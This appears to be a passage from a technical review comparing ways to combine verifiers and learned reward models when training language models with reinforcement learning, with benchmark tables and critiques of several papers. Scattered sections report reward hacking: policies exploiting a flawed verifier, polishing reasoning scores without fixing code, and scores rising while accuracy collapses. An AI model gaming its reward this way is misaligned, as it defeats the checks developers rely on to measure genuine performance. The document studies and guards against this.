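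The formulas also handle the verifier's mistakes differently. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, the gate and the product ignore its score, while HERO and the Qwen formula can rank it above the other rejected answers. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, HERO gives it at least 0.95, whereas the product can reduce its reward to almost zero. When Damani and colleagues tested the product on a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier, the policy's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, while a policy trained on the verdict alone learned to exploit the flaw.

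The product can also preserve qualities that tests don't measure. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, training on the product raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training on test results alone led the policy to rewrite whole programs. In both experiments, the score came from a second model that learned to distinguish the policy's answers from human-written ones. Training that model required human examples but no preference pairs.

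### Scoring only the answers that pass

The reward model from Fan, Zhang and colleagues scores only the reasoning that the policy writes before its code. To make preference pairs, they had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write its reasoning for a problem, then an improved version and a version with a subtle flaw, such as a gap in the logic. Each pair ranks two of these three versions. On 219 hand-checked pairs, the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

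Even this modest judge seems to have helped. The policy averaged 50.4 on a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9 after training on test results and formatting, and 58.5 after training that also used the gated score. Almost half of the last gain comes from the easy and medium parts of LiveCodeBench. The percentages for those parts are consistent with sets of 41 and 53 problems. If those are the actual sizes, the policy solved only seven more problems there.

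The same reward model, trained on reasoning about code, also supplied the score in a math training run. The policy averaged 51.5 over three tests, compared with 48.0 when trained without the score. Accuracy on MATH problems stayed at 83.0%, and more than half of the gain came from two extra problems on a 30-question contest. The result is therefore weak evidence that code pairs can help train a math policy.

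Fan, Zhang and colleagues also tried adding the reasoning score without a gate, which is the Qwen formula apart from a constant and the formatting point. This gave the worst coding results of the formulas they compared over the first 500 steps. The reasoning score rose to almost 1.0 within 50 steps, but the policy's coding performance stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate.

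A score between 0 and 1 can't lift a failing program above a working one, so ranking them wrongly doesn't explain the poor result. More likely, the policy learned to earn a higher reward for failing programs by making its reasoning look better without fixing the code. The strict gate prevents this. But when every program in a group passes, their rewards differ only by the score, so the policy can still learn to exploit the score with working code.

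### How Qwen2.5-Math limited the risk

Yang and colleagues used the same kind of sum for math and released strong models, but they did not compare it with using the verdict alone. They trained their reward model on six solutions to each of 618,000 problems, using an answer check to sort the solutions into right and wrong. The training loss averages over each problem's pairs, so a problem with nine pairs counts no more than one with five. Without this averaging, keeping every pair would give extra weight to problems solved about half the time.

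For reinforcement learning, they also selected 66,000 problems that their fine-tuned models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, and the policy wrote 32 answers to each. If a policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, all 32 answers will be wrong only about once in 10,000 groups. With eight answers per group, the number Tao and colleagues used for one of their two policies, that happens in 10% of groups. The Qwen policy therefore seldom had to learn from groups in which every answer was wrong and only the reward model's score separated them.

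The reward model, trained on pairs labeled by a verifier, also helped select answers when it had no answer key. On seven English-language tests, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.9 with one answer per problem, 66.2 with a majority vote over eight answers, and 68.9 when the reward model picked the best of eight.

### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained two policies, one built on Qwen3-4B-Base and the other on OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model. Each run used 2,000 problems that were easy to check, hard to check, or an even mix of the two. The reward came from the reward model AceMath-7B-RM alone, the checker alone, or HERO, which combines the two. The table gives averages over four tests with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check answers. For the hard-to-check tests, a GPT model compared each answer with the reference.

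| Training problems | Reward | Qwen, easy to check | Qwen, hard to check | OctoThinker, easy to check | OctoThinker, hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| Easy to check | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
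| Hard to check | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO beat the better of the two single rewards in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, but the size of each gain is less certain. In the learning curves for the Qwen policy, the HERO run starts at 72.8% on MATH problems and the verifier run at 69.2%. Both runs began from the same model, so this 3.6-point gap existed before the reward could have had any effect. HERO's later lead on that test was 4 to 8 points.

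For the OctoThinker policy trained on easily checked problems, HERO's higher average came from one of the two tests, a set of about 750 textbook problems. On the other test, the 250 hard-to-check problems that Xu and colleagues compiled, the policy scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with the verifier.

Some of the reward model's results look unreliable. Qwen's results after training with it are identical on all four easily checked tests whether the training problems were hard to check or mixed, which is implausible for two separate runs. In another analysis, a policy trained on the reward model's scores with hard-to-check problems fell from about 75% accuracy on MATH problems at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost to zero by step 150, while the scores kept rising. The results in the table presumably come from before such a collapse, so they make training on the score alone look safer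 than it was.

### Which parts of HERO matter

Tao and colleagues also varied HERO's parts for the Qwen policy trained on easily checked problems. The last column covers only Xu and colleagues' 250 problems, so HERO's score there differs from the 66.3 above.

| Reward | Four easily checked tests | 250 hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Scores count only among rejected answers | 61.4 | 68.4 |
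| Scores count only among accepted answers | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Scores count in neither group | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Widths of 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Widths of 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| No prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| Plain sum, half the weight on the verdict | 58.7 | 61.4 |

The scores helped most among rejected answers, which Fan, Zhang and colleagues' gate excludes. This conflict may arise because the two reward models rate different things. AceMath-7B-RM learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, so a high score among rejected answers can point to a nearly correct solution or to a correct one that the checker failed to recognize. The *ReCode* model rates the reasoning, which can be good even when the program fails.

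The reward model's size made little difference. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.8 points higher on one set of tests and 1.8 points lower on the other.

HERO was sensitive to its widths. With widths of 0.2, it did no better on the easily checked tests than with no scores. On mixed training problems, widths of 0.1 gave 58.8 on these tests, but widths of 0.05 gave only 56.4, close to the verifier's 56.1. The main results use the widths that did best on these same tests. The verifier and the reward model had no comparable setting to tune, so the comparison somewhat favors HERO.

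### What GRPO does to HERO's rewards

HERO uses narrow ranges to keep the reward model's influence small, but whether this works depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

If four wrong answers have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, HERO gives them rewards of 0.05, 0.01, −0.03 and −0.05. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.43, 0.39, −0.65 and −1.17. The raw scores or any other value of α would give the same advantages, so a small α does not limit the reward model's influence when every answer in a group is wrong. The first wrong answer even gets a larger advantage than the best correct answer in the earlier example, which had 1.09.

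Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels HERO's prompt weighting. To emphasize harder prompts, Tao and colleagues multiply all the rewards on a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. The weight ranges from 0.5 to 2.0 in the main text and from 0.4 to 3.0 in the appendix. Doubling every reward in a group also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change.

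Tao and colleagues trained with GRPO in the verl library, and their tables of settings don't mention the division. verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to turn it off for a variant called Dr. GRPO, so ordinary GRPO runs presumably have it on. If Tao and colleagues left it on, the prompt weights could not have caused the gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points in the table. The larger gain is nine or ten problems out of 250, and a single score on that test has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain it. The ablation therefore doesn't show which version they used.

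The main results don't settle the question either. Tao and colleagues report that many of the hard-to-check training problems had no accepted answers, so on those problems, with the division on, HERO should behave much like the reward model alone. It did for the Qwen policy, where HERO led the reward model by only 1.7 points on the easily checked tests, but for OctoThinker it led by 5.6 points.

Without the division, HERO would work as intended. The first of the four wrong answers would have an advantage of 0.055, a tenth of the 0.55 that the best correct answer gets in the mixed group, and the prompt weights would have an effect. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports that the division makes training more stable on GSM8K and on synthetic tasks.

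A developer can also keep the learned score out of the division. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) does this for a model that fixes compilation errors over several steps. Each attempt gets a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the code compiles and whether the repair is consistent with a reference. A judge scores the steps only in attempts that compile. These scores shift credit between the steps of one attempt and do not affect how the attempt compares with others.

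*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) changes the normalization. According to the paper, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and similar methods only shift and rescale the rewards, so an extreme reward stays extreme. Its method instead ranks the rewards and maps the ranks onto a fixed distribution. This limits outliers, but ranking alone would not fix HERO's all-wrong groups, because the order would still come from the reward model's scores.

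### Why HERO gained where Tülu 3's sum did not

Adding a general reward model's score to the verdict lowered Tülu 3's GSM8K results. HERO differs from that experiment in its formula, reward model, algorithm and training problems. The plain sum in the table above uses HERO's reward model and policy, so it helps separate the formula's effect from those of the other differences. It reached 58.7 on the easily checked tests, about the same as the verifier's 58.3, so adding the score did little harm in this setting. HERO's formula reached 62.0.

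The results showed no clear trend as the weights in the sum changed, though. The result was 57.6 when the verdict had 10% of the weight and 55.9 when it had 90%. At 90%, the result should have been close to the verifier's 58.3, unless the scores were still large enough to dominate the sum. Differences of two or three points may also be partly due to chance.

AceMath-7B-RM's math training probably explains part of the contrast with Tülu 3, whose reward model was trained on UltraFeedback's general pairs. Tao and colleagues checked AceMath-7B-RM on answers from step 250 of a training run. Within a group, a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time on average. The scores largely agreed with the verdict in most groups, but were close to chance in about one group in seven.

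The scores were also more useful with GRPO, because they provide a training signal when all the verdicts in a group agree. Tülu 3 used PPO, which could learn from such answers without scores because it had a value model. Tülu 3's policy was also already good at GSM8K, which left less room for a score to improve it.

Nobody seems to have tested HERO's formula with a general reward model, which would show how much the math training matters. In the closest test, Fan, Zhang and colleagues kept the same gate but replaced their reward model with a general one from Skywork. The policy then did worse on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 steps. But the Skywork model had never learned to score reasoning separately from an answer, so the result is weak evidence about math and code pairs in general.

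Testing HERO or the gate with random scores would show how much of the gain comes from the reward model's judgment, but neither project included this test. No other group appears to have replicated HERO.

### Which pairs suit a hybrid reward

When the verifier's verdict is used as a gate, the reward model's score only ranks the answers that pass. Training pairs made of one answer the verifier accepted and one it rejected never show which of two correct answers is better, though a reward model trained on them might still give a lower score to a correct answer reached by a lucky guess. Labels for the quality of the reasoning, or for readability and security in code, suit a gate better because they rank answers that get the same verdict.

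HERO makes more direct use of verifier-split pairs because it also scores rejected answers. If the checker rejects a correct solution for its format, a reward model trained on such pairs can rank it above the other rejected answers. But a better verifier can accept the solution outright. Tao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compare each answer with the reference and used its verdict as the reward. With this reward, the Qwen policy trained on mixed problems averaged 58.0 on easily checked tests and 63.3 on hard-to-check ones. HERO averaged 58.8 and 64.1, 0.8 points higher on each. HERO's lead was larger, at 3.9 and 3.8 points, when the training problems were easily checked.

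Stronger verifiers may narrow that lead. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human annotators on 95% of 168 difficult answer comparisons. Tao and colleagues did not combine HERO with such a verifier. It would wrongly reject few correct answers, so the scores in the rejected group would mostly rank wrong answers. Verifier-split pairs contain no labels for that ranking either.

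## Using a verifier on some prompts and a reward model on others

A hybrid reward gives each answer both a verdict and a score, but a simpler and more common design uses only one of them for each prompt. If the prompt comes with a reference answer or tests, a verifier judges the policy's answers. Otherwise, a reward model scores them. For example, the verifier would judge answers to the prime-number problem, and the reward model would score explanations of why 1 is not a prime.

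GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to one prompt, so the verifier's rewards and the reward model's scores don't need a common scale. PPO with one answer per prompt has no such groups, so the prompts with the larger rewards can dominate training unless the developer rescales one kind of reward.

### How three developers divide their prompts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, entirely on math, code and logic problems, using rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek did not use a learned reward on these tasks because it had observed that policies learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each,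 or about 5.3 million answers, roughly 50 times as many as Tülu 3's PPO run. Generating that many answers would have given the policy far more chances to find one that a reward model overrates.

To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added reward models for general prompts and kept rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts. It used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training longer with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

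DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, all on non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also dropped the learned score on checkable prompts. A developer can evidently build a strong reasoning model this way, but the result doesn't show whether adding reasoning pairs to the reward model's data would have improved answers to general questions.

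StepFun, another AI company, divides its prompts in a similar way but relies more on language models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rules to check logic, instruction following and code, and model-based verifiers to check answers in science and math. In a test of 450 training steps on an internal model, these verifiers did 2.0% better on average than the rule-based checker Math-Verify.

When a prompt's answers can't be checked, a generative reward model estimates the probability that the policy's answer is better than a fixed reference answer. StepFun penalizes long answers and gives no reward for invented citations or overconfident claims. In each round, the policy generates 4,096 answers to preference prompts and the same number to reasoning prompts, so the learned reward plays a large part in training.

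StepFun trained an additional verifier to detect cases where the judge picks the better answer for a bad reason, the problem that Chen, Huang and colleagues measured in their own judges. Lowering the judge's training reward in those cases improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. The judge started from StepFun's fine-tuned model, which had already been trained on about 68,000 math and 86,000 code examples. It could therefore have learned a good deal of math and code from those examples, whatever its preference pairs contained.

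JetBrains trained Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter coding model, without a reward model. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain that a program can check the answers to all of their roughly 260,000 training prompts, so they avoided a reward model, whose noise could dominate training. Almost half of the prompts are math or code, and the rest cover tool use, instruction following, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. The claim that all of these can be checked is slightly overstated, since one of the verifiers is a language model that grades free-form answers. But the mix has no category for open-ended conversation, so a general reward model would have been of little use.

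The verifiers still missed a problem that users would notice. One version of Mellum 2 is supposed to answer directly, but in an early run its answers began to include expressions such as "wait" or "let me think", with an average of 7.3 per math answer near the end of training. The answers were often correct, so the verifiers rewarded them. Kojic and colleagues then reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of these expressions, and the average fell to 0.6. A reward model might have penalized the expressions without a special rule, but the rule was easy to write once the developers had seen the problem.

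### Keeping the judge ahead of the policy

A reward model for chat may have to improve as the policy does, unlike a checker for arithmetic. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that larger, more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model is smaller. Judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem but did not remove it, so NVIDIA built a judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, which has 550 billion parameters.

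NVIDIA used this judge to train a chat model, one of more than ten specialists whose skills it then combined in the final model. NVIDIA trained other specialists with tests and answer checks. Much of the reward for instruction following and factuality also came from such checks, but NVIDIA mixed in prompts scored by a reward model to preserve the general quality of the answers.

Developers can also give the judge written criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that Moonshot used explicit success and evaluation criteria when training Kimi K2, a large open model. It also reports that Omni Thinker combined rule-based rewards with preferences based on such criteria for dialogue and writing.

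Checkable prompts could help keep a judge of open-ended answers up to date. While the policy trains on math and code, the verifier checks its newest answers, and the developer can use the verdicts to train the judge at almost no extra cost. Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest that new answers matter, since training their judge on other models' answers made it a slightly worse source of reward than no training. Math and code comparisons are less certain to make the judge better at anything else. Paul and colleagues found that training on correct and incorrect programs taught a reward model little about readability.

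### Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage

Nemotron-Cascade, an earlier NVIDIA project, uses verifiers and a reward model in separate stages instead of mixing their prompts. After fine-tuning, the policy first trains with the reward model on general prompts, then with verifiers on instruction following, math, competitive programming and software repair, in that order.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* on 82,000 pairs, starting from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 36,000 of the pairs came from HelpSteer3, including its STEM and code parts, and 10,000 from its predecessor, HelpSteer2. Most of the rest paired a weaker model's good answer with a stronger model's answer to a slightly altered question, so the reward model could not rank them just by recognizing the stronger model's style.

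Wang and colleagues did not use the reward model to score math or competitive programming during policy training, although its own training data included STEM and code pairs. They expected verifiers to be more reliable for these tasks. When they left math prompts in during early experiments, the policy's score on AIME 2025, a difficult math contest, fell by 2%.

The preference stage nevertheless improved math and code scores. The table shows scores after successive stages for 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models. The last column gives the finished model's score, after the code and software stages.

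| Model | Test | After fine-tuning | After reward model stage | After instruction stage | After math stage | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| 8B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.1 |
| 14B | AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 14B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

On LiveCodeBench, the reward model stage produced 10.5 points of the smaller model's 14.4-point gain and 9.2 points of the larger model's 11.5-point gain. On AIME, it produced about a third of each model's gain.

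Wang and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to shorter and less repetitive answers, which leave more room to finish a solution within the length limit. The reward model didn't have to be good at judging code for this to happen. It gave low scores to answers whose reasoning never finished, and this alone trains the policy to be brief. The stage also came first, so it could make the easy gains, as DPO did in Tülu 3. The policy became much worse at following precise instructions (the smaller model dropped 20.7 points on one test), but the next stage more than reversed this.

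In an early study, Wang and colleagues put the math and code stages first. They changed the order after finding that math training starts from a higher level and takes fewer steps when it follows the reward model stage.

They also compared reward models of different sizes, trained from the same family of Qwen models, on a separate 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025 with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while code results differed by less than 1%. The reward model's size therefore affected math scores even though the policy got no reward on math problems. The experiments did not include a reward model trained without the STEM and code pairs, so they can't show what those pairs contributed.

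Nemotron-Cascade also includes prompts that fit neither category. A program can check whether a summary has fewer than 300 words, but not whether it is good. When Wang and colleagues used only the program's result for such prompts, the policy did worse on general chat. For the models that always reason before answering, they added the reward model's score to the program's result, but only when the answer met the constraints.

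### Testing the prompts and the reward separately

A policy trained with a verifier on math differs from one trained with a reward model on chat in both prompts and reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of these two differences by also training a policy with a reward model on math. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, on 5,000 prompts with the same PPO settings.

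The math prompts came from the MATH training set. The web prompts were questions from many subjects, mostly in science and engineering, with known answers. The chat prompts came from UltraFeedback and had no reference answers. The reward was either a verifier's result or a score from Skywork V2, a general reward model that was never given a reference answer. A rule-based verifier checked the math answers, and a small language model compared the web answers with the references.

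In the table, the math column averages four tests, including three years of AIME, which also has its own column. The code column averages HumanEval and MBPP. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests and measure how often another language model prefers the policy's answers over a GPT-4 model's. The AlpacaEval 2 figure corrects for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | Math | AIME | Code | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
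|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.4 | 7.7 | 51.3 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 45.8 | 14.3 | 72.0 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 44.5 | 12.5 | 69.4 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 45.4 | 12.1 | 73.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 45.5 | 11.4 | 67.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 45.7 | 11.7 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model for both | 45.5 | 12.9 | 68.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
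| Half math, half chat | Verifier for math, reward model for chat | 46.4 | 14.1 | 70.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half web, half chat | Verifier for web, reward model for chat | 45.0 | 11.4 | 71.5 | 43.6 | 72.9 |

Training on the same math prompts raised math scores by 6.1 points with the reward model and 7.4 with the verifier. On web prompts, the two did equally well in math. Training on chat prompts alone also matched the verifier, except on AIME. Code scores were a few points lower with the reward model. The math and web prompts contain almost no programming, so the reward model can't have caused this by misjudging programs.

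The choice of reward affected open-ended answers much more. With a verifier, AlpacaEval scores stayed at 35.1 or below, even with more data. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored 30.3. With the reward model, scores rose from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended.

### One reward model or two kinds of reward

In the rows with half math and half chat prompts, using a single reward model for everything kept the math gains and reached 54.0 on AlpacaEval, nearly 20 points more than with math prompts alone. Compared with the single reward model, the usual split, with a verifier for the math half, raised the math average by 0.9 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5, while Arena-Hard hardly changed.

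Even the split version's small advantage in math is doubtful. Yin and colleagues trained the version with a single reward model twice, with different random seeds, and the table shows the run that did worse in math. The other run had the same math average as the split version, 46.4, and a slightly higher AIME score, 14.4. Its AlpacaEval score was 52.5, still 6 points higher than the split version's.

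The split with web prompts did worse on open-ended requests than the reward model did with web prompts alone, even though half of the split's prompts were chat. No run used the reward model for both web and chat prompts, which would have been the exact comparison.

The way Yin and colleagues combined the rewards may explain part of this drawback. In the split runs, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. A 4-point difference between two chat answers then becomes 0.2, compared with 1 between a right and a wrong math answer, so the chat prompts may have had too little influence on the policy. A smaller divisor might have worked better, and so might GRPO, which would have made the rescaling unnecessary.

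The main pattern held for other policies. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.0 on math when trained with the verifier on math prompts, 47.5 with the reward model on math prompts and 47.6 with the reward model on chat prompts. Training with the verifier gave the lowest AIME score of the three, so its advantage on the hardest problems did not extend to the larger policy. The gap on open-ended tasks was again large, with AlpacaEval scores of 35.6, 39.1 and 63.6 in the same order. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores to all the 4-billion-parameter policies it assessed, but it still gave the highest score by a clear margin to the one trained on chat.

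### Training with the two rewards in turn

Yin and colleagues also applied the rewards one after the other, using 5,000 prompts in each stage.

| First stage | Second stage | Math | AIME | Code | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier on math | Reward model on chat | 48.1 | 14.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Verifier on web | Reward model on chat | 46.6 | 14.2 | 72.4 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
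| Reward model on chat | Verifier on math | 46.2 | 13.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Reward model on chat | Verifier on web | 45.8 | 12.2 | 72.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Starting with the verifier on math gave the best math results of any 4-billion-parameter run, and the chat stage did not undo them. In the opposite order, math training lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2, while web training left it almost unchanged. Each of these policies had twice as many training steps as those in the first table, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Comparing the two orders with each other is better, and using the verifier on math first scored about 2 points higher in math and about 3 points lower on AlpacaEval.

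Wang and colleagues preferred the opposite order, but their policies were fine-tuned reasoning models that wrote very long and repetitive answers, which the reward model stage shortened before math training began. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote fairly short solutions to math problems from the start.

### What the math results say about the reward model

These results suggest that a general reward model can provide a usable reward on math, at least for a small pretrained policy. But the math gains don't prove that the reward model recognized correct answers, because training on chat prompts worked about as well as training on math problems, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about math or statistics. With about 1,000 chat prompts, of which perhaps 43 were about math, the policy's score on 500 MATH problems rose from 71.6 to 76.4. With 5,000 it reached 79.2.

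Much of this improvement may come from the policy learning to use abilities it already had. Fan and colleagues found that even an untrained reward model could raise a policy's MATH score by 13 points. Yin and colleagues did not include that control, but when they started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had already learned to answer questions, the score on the same 500 problems rose by only 3 to 4 points with each of the three combinations of math or chat prompts and rewards.

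Yin and colleagues argue that the policies did learn to reason better. In their error analysis of the 500 problems, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted correct answers were rare even before training. However, their count of reasoning errors included answers that repeated endlessly or only restated the problem, so some of the decline could reflect policies learning to finish their answers.

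The evidence is less favorable to a learned reward on math when the policy is stronger. Aggarwal and colleagues started with a policy that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and training it on Skywork V2's scores gained less than a point on math contests. Nemotron-Cascade's policy could already solve most AIME problems, and it did worse when the reward model scored math. Qwen3-4B-Base solved fewer than 8% of AIME problems before training, so it had more to gain from almost any sensible reward.

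Another reason to keep a reward model competent in math and code is that some chat prompts require it. Based on the shares Yin and colleagues report, about 220 of the 5,000 chat prompts concern math or statistics and 1,200 concern technology and computing. One asks for a worked numerical example of a method for simplifying large datasets. None of these prompts has a reference answer, so they would all still go to the reward model.

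That supports keeping the reward model good at math, but it doesn't show that math and code pairs make it so. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat run with two smaller Skywork reward models, and the policies did about as well in math. All three reward models had trained on the same preference data, so the experiment varied their size and starting network but not the preference pairs. This setup would suit the clean experiment outlined earlier, because each policy run took only about three hours on eight GPUs.
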